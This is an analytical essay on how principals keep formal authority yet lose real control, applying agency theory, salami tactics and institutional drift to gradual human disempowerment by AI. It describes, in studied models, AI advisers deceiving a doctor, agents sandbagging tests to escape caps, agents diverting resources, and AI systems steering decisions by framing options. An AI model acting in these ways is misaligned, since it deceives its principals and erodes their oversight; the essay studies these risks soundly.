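# How people can lose practical control while keeping their formal rights, and whether advanced AI could cause it

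## What is the difference between holding a right and having control?

A person who holds a right is entitled to decide a matter, or to overrule someone else's decision, and other people accept the result as valid. That person has control only if using the right changes what happens. People who hold a right usually have control too, but they can lose it slowly, without anyone breaking a rule. A monarch can keep the crown, voters the vote and owners their shares while somebody else comes to make the decisions. Historians, lawyers and economists have described many such cases. More recently, some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI could cause humanity as a whole to lose control in the same way.

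In an invented example, the charter of a firm that makes industrial pumps lets its five-member board dismiss the manager at any meeting by simple majority. Thirty years ago every board member had run a factory, but they have since retired one by one, and their successors know little about pumps. The manager has moved the accounts and supplier contracts into a system that only her own staff understand, and the two deputies who might have replaced her have left. The board still meets every quarter, reads the report she writes and votes on it. Nobody proposes dismissing her, because the firm would miss its deliveries within a week and the bank would call in its loan.

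The board has formal authority, the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, which lawyers call de jure power. It lacks de facto control, the ability to change what happens by using one's powers without losing more than one can bear. The manager has leverage, meaning what others would lose if a person or group withdrew its work, money, obedience or force. Economists call the board the principal and the manager, who acts on its behalf, the agent. If she gets more than the normal pay for her job because the board cannot fully check or replace her, the excess is an agency rent. A board that approves her plans without the knowledge, time or freedom to reject them is rubber-stamping. Once she makes all its decisions in practice, its members are figureheads.

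Where does her leverage come from? The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, traced it to dependence. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B's dependence grows with how much B wants the things A can provide, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to switch to another source. The pump firm's board wants a working factory as much as it did thirty years ago, but fewer people other than the manager can now run one. The charter affects this balance only by giving the board something the manager needs, such as her job, and she needs that less if she has other offers. Emerson's account also suggests that the board should have trained a deputy, because having an alternative to the manager would have increased its power more than a stronger dismissal clause.

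### A test for control

If someone who holds a right came to want to change what is happening now, and used the right to try, would the outcome change without placing a burden on them that they couldn't bear?

The contrary wish matters because people often get what they want for reasons unrelated to their power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses two definitions by the political theorist Brian Barry that make this distinction precise. Barry defines "luck" as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and "decisiveness" as how much trying raises that probability. An actor who remains decisive against a wider range of opposition has more power. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

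Two boards can have identical records during years of agreement with their managers and still differ greatly in control, as some invented numbers show. Both boards and their managers want their factories to expand, so each board gets its expansion with probability 0.95 without having to insist. Then both boards change their minds. If they keep quiet, each has a 0.05 chance of seeing the expansion stopped. When the board with a deputy in waiting orders a stop, that chance rises to 0.90. When the pump firm's board gives the same order, it rises only to 0.10. Decisiveness is the increase in probability that the order produces, so it is 0.85 for the first board and 0.05 for the second.

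Lukes and Haglund distrust the word "luck". The political scientist Keith Dowding had used Barry's idea to argue that capitalists are "systematically lucky", since governments protect their interests without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund reply that owners constrain politicians simply by doing business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how owners invest. This seems right, so we shouldn't read too much into inaction. A holder who never acts may be powerless, or may be so powerful that everyone else adjusts in advance. Dowding distinguishes the powerful from the merely lucky much as the test above does, by whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

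Control requires being able to direct an outcome, not just influence it. In an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A man who is not a police officer stands in the road and waves his arms at the traffic. Drivers swerve and slow down, so he influences them, but he cannot direct them. A board is in the same position if the manager responds to its objections by rewriting two slides and carrying on.

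The clause about cost matters too, because almost anyone with a formal power can change something by wrecking it. The pump firm's board, for example, could dismiss its manager and bankrupt the company. No sharp line separates a bearable cost from a ruinous one, so control comes in degrees. It also varies by subject, since the same board may still set the dividend while having no say over what the factory makes. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) conclude that a statement about control is incomplete until it specifies who has it and at what level.

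They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This definition shows a weakness in the test, which assumes that the holder forms a contrary wish. A board that learns about the factory only from the manager's reports may never form one. A fair version of the test therefore uses the wish the board would have if it knew what the manager knows.

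### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The test separates four situations, which the pump firm can illustrate in turn.

| Situation | Does the right still exist? | What would happen if the holder used it? | In the pump firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocable delegation | Yes | The holder would take the work back | The manager does all the purchasing, and a deputy knows the suppliers |
| Unused control | Yes | The outcome would change, though nobody has tried for years | The board has never dismissed anyone, and the manager drops plans she expects it to refuse |
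| Lost control | Yes | Nothing much would change, or only at a ruinous cost | The board may dismiss the manager and cannot run the firm without her |
| Abolished right | No | The holder has nothing to use | A new charter gives the manager her post for life |

Delegation by itself is harmless, and large organisations couldn't function without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about handing decisions to AI. People who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, ways to replace whatever they delegated to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes a problem when these weaken while it continues, as happened when the pump firm's deputies left.

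Unused control and lost control are the hardest pair to tell apart, because they look the same when there is no conflict. Emerson held that power exists as a potential and can be observed only when one party makes a demand that the other resists. The best evidence is therefore open conflict, which is rare, and the next best is whether there is a usable alternative. Abolishing a right is much easier to recognise, because the text that grants it changes on a known date, and opponents have something definite to oppose.

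Gradually losing control also differs from having it seized. In a coup or a conquest, somebody takes control by force, and people at the time can say when it happened. The distinction is not always sharp, since a conqueror may leave the local king on the throne as a figurehead. That king has as little control as one who was slowly sidelined, but he knows when he lost it and who took it.

The same contrast appears in the debate about AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts older scenarios, in which AI systems rapidly seize control, with newer ones, in which people lose their influence gradually. In the sudden version, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes it, AI systems with aims of their own act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving people for a time. The gradual version can happen without an abrupt act or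 a plot. Chin and colleagues argue that people can even lose control through disruption by AI without any AI gaining it. Similarly, if the pump firm's manager can't alter the scheduling software either, the board has lost control of the factory without her gaining it.

### Why the loss is hard to see from inside

The board sees no change in its own proceedings. It still meets on the usual dates, the chair calls the vote and the secretary files the minutes. Political scientists use the term institutional drift when a rule's effects change because circumstances have changed but the rule has not. A body that monitors only its rules will miss this kind of change.

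Titles and ceremonies can outlast the power that once came with them. When the Romans replaced their king with two consuls, one yearly sacrifice still required a king, so they appointed a priest with the title of king to perform it. The British Crown, the best-known living example, still turns bills into law by assenting to them but in practice no longer decides which bills pass. Those who hold the real power often have a good reason to keep such forms going. The pump firm's manager, for example, needs the board's vote to make her contracts valid.

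A board can also mistake getting its way for being in charge, when the manager simply wants roughly the same things. It could test its control only by trying to overrule her on something she cares about. That would be disruptive, and a failed attempt would show everyone how weak the board is, so a board that suspects it lacks control has some reason not to try.

Writers on AI expect the same difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority, but actual power has moved to automated processes that run whether or not humans take part. Both papers argue about what could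 happen, and neither reports an actual case.

### The claim about advanced AI

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A person gives it a task, and it chooses the intermediate steps, carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment system, checks the result and continues without asking for approval each time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by this ability to act and directly affect the systems around them. It reports that deployment of agents rose sharply in 2025, along with their autonomy. An AI agent is also an agent in the economist's sense when it acts on behalf of a principal.

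An AI is aligned to a particular person or organization if it does what they want. It matters whom the AI is aligned to, because a trading system aligned to a pension fund's manager may do nothing for the savers whose money it invests. An AI system that faithfully advises, bargains or invests for one person is that person's AI representative.

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces people, without any seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the term, argue that these systems serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and thought, and that this dependence could end. People might still vote, own property and sign documents throughout. The loss could stop at relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence falls while their living standards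 hold or even rise. It could also continue to absolute disempowerment, in which people lose the means to meet their basic needs.

In the relative case, as Kulveit and colleagues picture it, wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people live well on investment income or payments from the state. Crime falls and public services improve. AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions, and politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich by the usual measures.

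A falling share of the economy does not by itself mean that people have lost control. A town that produces a thousandth of its country's income can still decide where to put its school. Under relative disempowerment, people lose control only over the decisions they could no longer change if they wanted to, and a growing economy might leave them many decisions they could still change.

The claim that people have lost control permanently needs separate evidence from the claim that they have lost it. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between how much effective influence people have at a given time, which they place on a notional scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that people keep that influence or eventually regain it. Low influence does not establish that this probability is low, since people who have lost control of something may still have a realistic way to recover it.

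## How does an adviser come to make the decisions of the person who signs?

The pump firm's manager had leverage because she was hard to replace. An adviser whom the principal could easily replace can also end up making the principal's decisions, just by knowing more about the options. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens. In the model, a subordinate with no right to decide anything can have "real authority", which is much the same as de facto control.

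Suppose that the pump firm's board, back when it had a deputy in waiting, must choose a site for a new foundry. The several candidates all look alike until somebody investigates, and some would be disastrous, so nobody wants to pick one blindly. Building nothing earns zero. The board investigates, at a cost, and with probability E it learns what every site is worth. Otherwise it learns nothing. The manager also investigates, and with probability e learns what every site is worth, and otherwise learns nothing.

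If the board learns the facts, it picks the project it prefers. If only the manager learns them, she proposes the project she prefers and the board accepts it. If neither learns them, the firm builds nothing. The manager therefore decides with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the board learns the facts and e is the probability that the manager does.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed board does best to approve the adviser's proposal, even though it knows that she has interests of her own. The site she prefers will probably earn the board something, while refusing earns nothing and choosing another site at random risks disaster.

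How much the board loses depends on congruence, written α, which is the share of the board's best possible payoff that the manager's favourite site yields on average. If α is 1, she wants exactly what the board wants. If it is close to 0, her favourite is worth almost nothing to the board. In the simplest version, only the board's ideal site and the manager's are worth considering, and α is the probability that they are the same.

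Let B be the board's best payoff and g(E) the cost of investigating. The board's net payoff is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and it investigates up to the point where a little more knowledge costs as much as it brings in:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left-hand side shrinks as the manager becomes better informed (higher e) or as her preferences move closer to the board's (higher α), so a board with a good manager investigates less.

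Formal authority can still be useful to a board that knows nothing. If the manager might propose a site that would lose money, but can prove which sites would not, the board can refuse to sign until she provides the proof. Aghion and Tirole mention this as an exception, and it works only if the board can verify her proof.

### A worked example

Suppose the best site is worth 1 to the board, and investigating lowers its payoff by E²/2, so each step towards certainty lowers it by more than the last. The manager learns the facts 95% of the time (e = 0.95), and her favourite site is worth 90% of the board's best on average (α = 0.9). The board then chooses E = 1 − αe = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. The manager decides about 81% of the time (0.855 × 0.95). The board's net payoff is 0.145 + 0.855 × 0.855 − 0.145²/2, or about 0.87.

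Then the manager starts thinking about her next job and prefers sites that will look good on her CV, so congruence falls to 0.5. The outcome depends on whether the board notices.

| Situation | Board's E | How often the manager decides | Board's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.145 | 81% | 0.87 |
| α = 0.5, and the board hasn't noticed | 0.145 | 81% | 0.54 |
| α = 0.5, and the board checks more | 0.525 | 45% | 0.61 |
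| No adviser at all | 1 | Never | 0.50 |

The board has acted sensibly in checking less as the advice improved, because each check became less worthwhile. But checking less also makes it harder for the board to notice if the advice gets worse. With E at 0.145, the board has roughly a one in five chance of getting no independent look at any of its next ten decisions. It might learn from results instead, but only if they come quickly and somebody can work out what the other sites would have earned.

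Noticing the problem recovers only about a fifth of the loss, because most of the damage comes from having an adviser who wants something different, and further checking is expensive. The board would probably do better to look for a new manager.

The board is still slightly better off with this manager than with none, even if it never notices the change, but not once α falls below 0.45. A board that always knew the true α could adjust its checking to suit, so it would never do worse than it would alone. In this example, then, the manager does real harm only when the board is badly mistaken about her.

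The board also still has control by the test of a contrary wish. It could afford to investigate more and get a different site, but it has mostly stopped investigating. It would lose control if investigating became ruinously expensive, for instance because the last director who understood foundries had retired.

The example leaves out the manager's reaction. Aghion and Tirole assume that she also weighs the effort of investigating against the chance of getting her way, so she investigates less when she expects the board to overrule her. If the board raised E to 0.525, e would fall somewhat and the board would end up with less than 0.61. A principal may therefore be right to supervise less closely, because close supervision discourages subordinates from finding good proposals even as it protects the principal from bad ones.

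Giving the manager the formal right to choose would encourage her further and leave the board with even less reason to learn anything. Similarly, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a 2020 model by Susan Athey and colleagues in which workers stop gathering information if an AI often makes the decisions. The paper concludes from this model that a firm may do best to leave the decision with people even where the AI predicts better. This is a good argument for letting people keep formal authority, but the board in the example kept its authority and still stopped informing itself.

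### Expertise, the agenda and overload

Aghion and Tirole started from the sociologist Max Weber's observation that officials own neither the offices nor the equipment they work with, yet may exert substantial control over the administration. In their model, as in Weber's account, a subordinate can gain control by knowing things the superior does not.

An expert can also affect how hard it is for the principal to become informed. In an extension of the model, the manager has background knowledge that would make the board's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes the board more likely to choose for itself. If the board does, she gets a fraction β of what her own favourite would give her. If it doesn't, she gets her own favourite with probability e. So she shares what she knows only if β is greater than e. A manager with e = 0.95 would withhold it unless the board's favourite gave her more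 than 95% of what her own would.

This means that a more capable adviser, who is better at finding things out, has more reason to keep her principal ignorant. It also means that she stays silent partly because the board has the right to overrule her. If the board had given up that right, she could explain everything without risk.

A principal who knows all the facts may still not get the outcome they want if someone else decides what goes to the vote. In the late 1970s the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an official who proposes a single budget that voters can only accept or reject. Suppose the pump firm's board would like to spend £10 million on maintenance, but if it rejects the manager's proposal, the existing contracts lapse and spending drops to £4 million. If the board dislikes overspending as much as underspending, it will accept anything up to £16 million,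 since 16 is no further from 10 than 4 is. If spending instead stayed at £10 million after a rejection, the manager could not get more than that.

The manager's power here comes from how bad it would be to refuse her proposal, so studying maintenance wouldn't help the directors. They need the right to amend the proposal, or a better fallback if they refuse it.

Most real proposals combine control of the agenda with control of information, so the person who signs chooses freely from the listed options but never learns which were left out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which examines AI systems that support managers' decisions, argues that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options to present and how to frame the trade-offs, while managers still sign off on the decision. It draws on economic theory about how a better-informed sender can steer a receiver by revealing facts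 selectively.

Overload leaves the principal less attention for each decision. Aghion and Tirole mention the large conglomerates of the 1960s, whose headquarters, according to a common complaint, were responsible for more businesses than they could understand or influence. In the worked example, if the board oversees five factories instead of one, each with an equally good manager, and the cost of investigating depends on its total effort, it learns the facts about any one factory with probability 0.029, and the managers make 92% of the decisions. If α fell to 0.5 at all five factories and the board noticed at once, it would raise that probability only to 0.105, and the managers would still make 85% of the decisions.

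Aghion and Tirole find that a well-run firm always operates with some overload in this sense. A boss with too many subordinates can't interfere much, and they know it, so they show more initiative. Merely promising not to interfere wouldn't have the same effect, because subordinates wouldn't believe it. Bosses therefore willingly accept some loss of control.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the board starts investigating only after the manager has proposed a new pump, and each month of delay loses a month of sales. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board should approve the pump without investigating if α/(1 − α) is at least as large as the board's initial chance per month of discovering the facts, multiplied by the number of months the pump will sell (ignoring interest). If that chance is 10% and α = 0.9, the board should do so for any pump that will sell for up to 90 months. If α =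 0.5, the limit is ten months. A trusted adviser in a fast-moving business may therefore never be checked.

### Do abler agents take more from their principals?

In the single foundry, the board gives up far more control to the original manager than it would to a less capable one, but it is also much better off. With α at 0.9, a weaker manager who learns the facts only half the time makes 23% of the decisions, and the board nets 0.60. The original manager makes 81% of them, and the board nets 0.87.

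This is close to the position of the economist Robin Hanson. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he responds to a 2019 scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose their influence to AI systems. Hanson reads the scenario as a claim about agency rents, which are what agents extract from the people they act for. On this reading, as AI agents grow more capable, they would extract so much that people ended up catastrophically worse off than before. Hanson finds nothing in the economics of agency to support that. He thinks it more natural to guess that rents grow roughly in line with the activity, so people who get twice as much done lose about twice as much to their agents and still come out ahead.

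Hanson lists many things that economists have identified as making agency problems worse, including hidden information and hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, fear of risk, agents who are one of a kind, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence is not on the list. The usual models already assume perfectly rational agents, and these agents typically earn modest rents.

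Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspects that the child is better off with a cleverer agent, or with a cleverer pool of agents to choose from, and thinks that anyone who believes AI is different should have to show why.

Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, answered with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong adds that many adult emperors, kings and tsars also fell to their advisers. On this view, economists find modest rents because they study places where courts and rivals punish an agent who goes too far. Hanson's conclusion would then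 hold only if institutions could still detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

Armstrong's examples show that agents sometimes take everything, but not that cleverer agents do so more often. To show that, we would need to know how often advisers deposed child rulers compared with adult ones, since the gap in ability was presumably larger for the children. The examples are also outright seizures of the throne, not gradual losses of control.

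Still, Armstrong has identified a gap in Hanson's argument. Most agency models assume that a court will enforce any contract. They also nearly always assume that the principal knows everything the agent might do, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an unforeseen and disastrous action is. And they usually treat both the principal and the agent as perfectly rational. Economists have built very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, partly because they more often study the reverse case, in which a shrewd firm designs contracts for customers who make mistakes. A small change in a model's assumptions can also reverse its result. So the fact that these models haven't shown clever agents to be dangerous is only weak evidence that such agents are safe.

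Hanson says that smarter agents are not more problematic "all else equal", but several items on Hanson's list could easily change with capability. A more capable agent may be harder to monitor and replace. On the other hand, people can copy an AI system much more easily than train another human expert, which might increase competition between agents and reduce rents.

Suppose the foundry's board believes that α is 0.9 and decides how much to check on that basis, but the true value is lower. As long as the true α is above 0.45, half of what the board believes, a more capable manager still leaves the board better off than a less capable one. Below 0.45, the more capable manager leaves it worse off, because the board relies on her more. If the true α is 0.2, for example, the board nets 0.44 with a manager who learns the facts half the time and only 0.30 with one who learns them 95% of the time.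 Hanson's claim therefore holds in this model as long as the principal's beliefs about the agent are roughly accurate.

Even modest rents might matter if agents could save them. Hanson accepts that AI systems that earn and keep an income could eventually control most capital, but he treats that as a separate and familiar worry. The possibility still weakens the reassurance, because an agent who takes a normal cut every year for long enough could become more powerful than the principal without any single year looking unusual.

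### Models with an abler agent

Since 2025 economists and computer scientists have begun to build the models that this debate lacked. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that principal-agent theory carries over to AI. When one AI system hands out subtasks to others, each works from text the supervisor hasn't seen and reasons in ways the supervisor can't fully inspect. If their goals also differ from the supervisor's, the supervisor is in the position of an employer who can't tell whether staff are working. This argument supports using the theory but doesn't establish how large the rents would be.

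*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) examines how much a hostile adviser can do when the person it advises checks its advice against known facts. In one example, a doctor knows that a treatment helps 40% of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0, so without further information the doctor treats nobody. An AI then receives one more fact about each patient, which splits the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%, and it reports which group needs treatment.

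In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this honestly, and the doctor gains 0.4 per patient. But a hostile AI could report instead that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That also averages out at 40%, so it passes the doctor's check. The doctor then treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. In this model, the doctor can protect against this by limiting how many patients the AI's information can affect. If a quarter of the population need treatment and the AI can single out only 1% of patients, it can cause at most 1% to receive the wrong treatment. A smaller group also limits the good that an honest AI could do.

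*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) comes closest to the point in dispute, because the principal in its model knows neither what the agent wants nor what it can do. The principal tests the agent and then caps its actions, for example with a spending limit. An able agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond its ability. The agent always wants to go further than the principal would like, and its bias is how much further. The ideal cap is lower for a more biased agent.

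In one example, bias rises with ability. An agent with full ability, 1, has a bias of 0.3, and its ideal cap is 0.7. An agent with ability 0.75 has a bias of only 0.2, and the principal can safely let it do everything it is able to do, which amounts to a cap of 0.75. The abler agent therefore gains by pretending to be the weaker one. The principal can't prevent this, and testing achieves no more than a single cap for everyone would. In another example, bias falls with ability. The ideal caps are then 0.9 for the abler agent and 0.75 for the weaker one, neither can gain by pretending, and the principal does as well as if it knew everything.

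In this model, an agent's ability is harmless, or even useful, if abler agents have goals closer to their principals' goals, but it makes testing useless if their goals are further apart. Bergemann and colleagues do not try to settle which is true of AI systems. That is an empirical question, and the older literature on agency couldn't have answered it either.

A principal need not hand over everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that delegating can be rational even when the principal would not trust the agent with every possible problem, as long as the agent does well enough on the problems likely to come up. A somewhat misaligned but very capable agent may be worth delegating to if it can reach opportunities the principal never would. In deciding whether to delegate, the principal has to account for this wider reach, because the agent will also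 meet problems the principal would never have faced.

Competition might restrain agents even where owners can't. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents and cannot undo what the agents have done with it. Each agent values the firm's profit, but also values scoring well on some task the owner never wanted. As agents across the economy divert more capacity to such tasks, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to return to the firm's work.

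A shared danger weakens this restraint. If diversion raises the risk of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output, honest work becomes less rewarding, but the agent's private score doesn't change. The economy can then settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot. Pinter got the low-diversion outcome using values that leading AI models suggested as plausible, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. The result only partly supports Hanson, because the market can discipline these agents only because they already care about profit.

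*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) treats people and a far more capable AI as two parties bargaining over resources, rather than as employer and employee. Each can count only on what it would have if cooperation broke down. If the AI doesn't care about people, they stay as well off as they were before AI only while it needs what they supply or they can inflict large losses on it.

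Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of all resources to be as well off as they were before. An AI that needs nothing from them will agree to leave them that much only if it would lose more than a tenth of everything it could produce in a breakdown. A very capable AI that still depended on human work would have to keep paying for it, so ability alone does not decide the outcome in Mohseni's model. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that an AI's need for people shrinks as its ability grows. That need might never end if new kinds of work that only people can do keep appearing.

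## Why do people accept small losses that add up to a large one?

The pump firm's board lost control over thirty years, and no single retirement or new computer system seemed worth opposing. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group resists any change that would take more than 3% of its influence and accepts smaller ones. If each change takes 2% of its remaining influence, the group keeps 0.98ⁿ of its original influence after n changes. That is about 90% after five changes, 82% after ten and 49% after 35, so the group can lose half its influence without facing a change it would have resisted.

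This calculation assumes that the threshold stays at 3%, that the group forgets each loss before the next one, that it never regains any influence, and that each loss shrinks as its influence does. If the group remembered its losses and refused to fall more than 10% below its starting point, it would resist the sixth change. If it forgot them but regained 1% of its influence between changes, it would take nearly twice as many changes to lose half. If every change took 2% of the group's original influence, the eighteenth would exceed 3% of what remained, and the group would start resisting with about two-thirds of its influence left.

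It can be sensible to resist only losses above a threshold, because resisting also uses up influence. If a fight would use up 3% of the group's influence, it makes no sense to start one just to save 2%. If one fight would end the whole series of demands, losing 3% is worthwhile. But if the other side comes back with a new demand after every fight, the group loses less by giving way each time than by winning each time. The group therefore needs both to notice the pattern and to find some way to make one refusal apply to all the later demands.

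### Salami tactics and faits accomplis

An opponent who understands this can take what they want in steps too small to be worth fighting over, which strategists call salami tactics. *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book on deterrence, gives the example of a child told to stay out of the water. The child sits on the bank and puts both feet in. If the parent allows that, the child stands up, then wades about, and before long the parent is shouting not to swim out of sight. It is unclear exactly when the child breaks the rule, and each step is only slightly worse than one the parent has already allowed.

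Most accounts trace the term "salami tactics" to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, who took power gradually. His party won 17% of the vote in November 1945, against 57% for the Smallholders' Party. In March 1946 the Communists pressed the Smallholders into expelling about twenty of their own deputies, then targeted others. By 1949 voters had only one list of candidates. Soviet troops were in the country throughout, so the small size of each demand was not the only reason the Smallholders gave way.

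States face the same difficulty with borders. Schelling observes that many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to fight over them is hard to make convincing. An opponent can exploit this with a fait accompli, a gain taken without asking or threatening first. The other side must then either accept the loss or start the fight itself.

States usually take land this way. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), by the political scientist Dan Altman, counted 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?*. Over the same period, only thirteen publicly declared threats led another state to hand over territory. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which summarises his later book on conquest, reports that large conquests have become rarer since 1945 but small seizures have continued. Before 1945, states attempting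 conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a lot of land, whereas today they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war.

The 2017 figures count successes, so they don't show how often either method fails. They also count individual seizures, many of which were never part of a series. A fait accompli can even be a single large act. War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. Altman's evidence therefore supports the claim that victims often let small losses stand, but it is much less informative about how often those losses add up.

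A defender can respond by drawing a line in advance. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats a crisis as a contest between a challenger trying to make gains by fait accompli and an opponent setting red lines to deter them. Announcing the line is often not enough. In slides published by NSI (2018), Altman suggests that the best tool is often a tripwire, a small force placed so that any advance would have to attack it. Western troops in West Berlin were one such force. They could not have held the city, but the Soviet Union could not take even a small part of it by force without risking a much larger war. A tripwire makes the smallest available slice bigger than the threshold in the opening sum. It can also provoke the other side, which may see the deployment itself as a fait accompli.

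### Drift, layering and conversion

The pump firm's board had no such opponent. Its directors retired, and the rules they left behind no longer worked as they had. Political scientists have described several ways an institution can change like this while its founding rules stay in force.

One reason is institutional drift, in which circumstances change but the rule doesn't. The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. By late 2025 consumer prices had risen by about half, so $7.25 bought only what about $4.80 had bought in 2009, and inflation has reduced its value further since. A vote in Congress to cut the wage by a third would have caused an uproar. Instead, the loss averaged about 2.5% a year, just below the threshold in the opening calculation. Even when it exceeded 6% in both 2021 and 2022, Congress didn't raise the rate.

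Drift may happen without anyone planning it, but people often resist correcting it. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), which did much to establish the idea, Jacob Hacker argued that American social programmes had mostly survived attempts to cut them but protected people less, because new risks appeared and opponents blocked the updates that would have covered them. The federal minimum wage has a similar history. In 2019 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it to $15, but the Senate never voted on it. Many states have set higher rates, so the federal rate matters less than it did.

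Layering adds something new beside an old rule without replacing it. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), summarising Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005), explains that these additions gradually change an institution's status and structure. In Britain, for example, a 1986 law let employees leave the state's earnings-related pension for a personal one, and millions did. The state scheme continued, but fewer voters depended on it.

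In conversion, people use an existing institution for a new purpose. Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) gives the example of an 1897 German law that put organisations of master craftsmen in charge of apprenticeships. The imperial government wanted the law to strengthen a conservative class against the labour movement. Over the following decades, unions came to help run the training system built on that law.

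James Mahoney and Thelen, in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), predict that the kind of change depends roughly on how easily opponents can block a change in the rules and how much discretion officials have in interpreting or enforcing them.

| | Little room for interpretation | A lot of room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block new rules | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents can't easily block new rules | Displacement, in which new rules replace the old | Conversion |

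If this is right, a right that is very hard to repeal is more likely to erode through layering or drift. A strong constitution may protect the wording of a right better than its effect. The minimum wage fits the prediction only partly, since opponents can block a bill at many points in Congress but inspectors have no discretion over the $7.25 rate.

### How one step makes the next easier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) examines why people accept a step when they would reject where it leads. He defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might find appealing, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A clear distinction between A and B doesn't protect you if those people go on to B anyway.

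Some of the mechanisms depend on people tolerating small changes. Volokh imagines a proposal to ban .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Most voters have limited time for politics and will not spend it on this, so they ignore the proposal or go along with the politicians, newspapers and campaign groups they generally trust. This favours small changes that established institutions support, or that a committed minority wants more strongly than the majority opposes. Reporters prefer new stories, so the sixth or seventh step in a series gets less coverage than the first.

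People also dislike looking petty or extreme. Suppose the pump firm's manager can sign contracts of up to £20,000 without asking, and she proposes raising the limit to £25,000. A director who objects on principle will seem to be accusing her of something, and may need her goodwill on another matter later in the meeting. If the directors raise the limit by a quarter every two years, it passes £180,000 after twenty years.

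Courts can also make a large change through small steps. A judge who finds four similar earlier rulings will tend to accept the pattern and perhaps extend it slightly, but will look much harder at a ruling that differs greatly from the others. A series of small extensions therefore attracts less scrutiny than one large extension to the same point. The judges may not intend the overall change, since each is trying to apply a vague rule to a new case and habitually describes the result as what the rule always meant.

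An early step can also make a later one easier. Volokh gives the example of gun registration, which would let the government know whose homes to search if it later decided to confiscate guns. At the pump firm, once the manager's staff have moved the accounts into their own system, moving the supplier contracts there takes little extra work.

All this makes it plausible that small steps meet less resistance, but Volokh relies mostly on hypothetical cases and calls for empirical research. He also accepts that small changes may sometimes provoke more opposition in total than one large change. He finds only two of six possible routes from gun registration to confiscation fairly plausible, and neither depends on people ignoring small changes.

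A step that shifts political power works even if everyone is paying attention and nobody's opinions change. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half don't own guns and support the ban by 75% to 25%. Total opposition is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%

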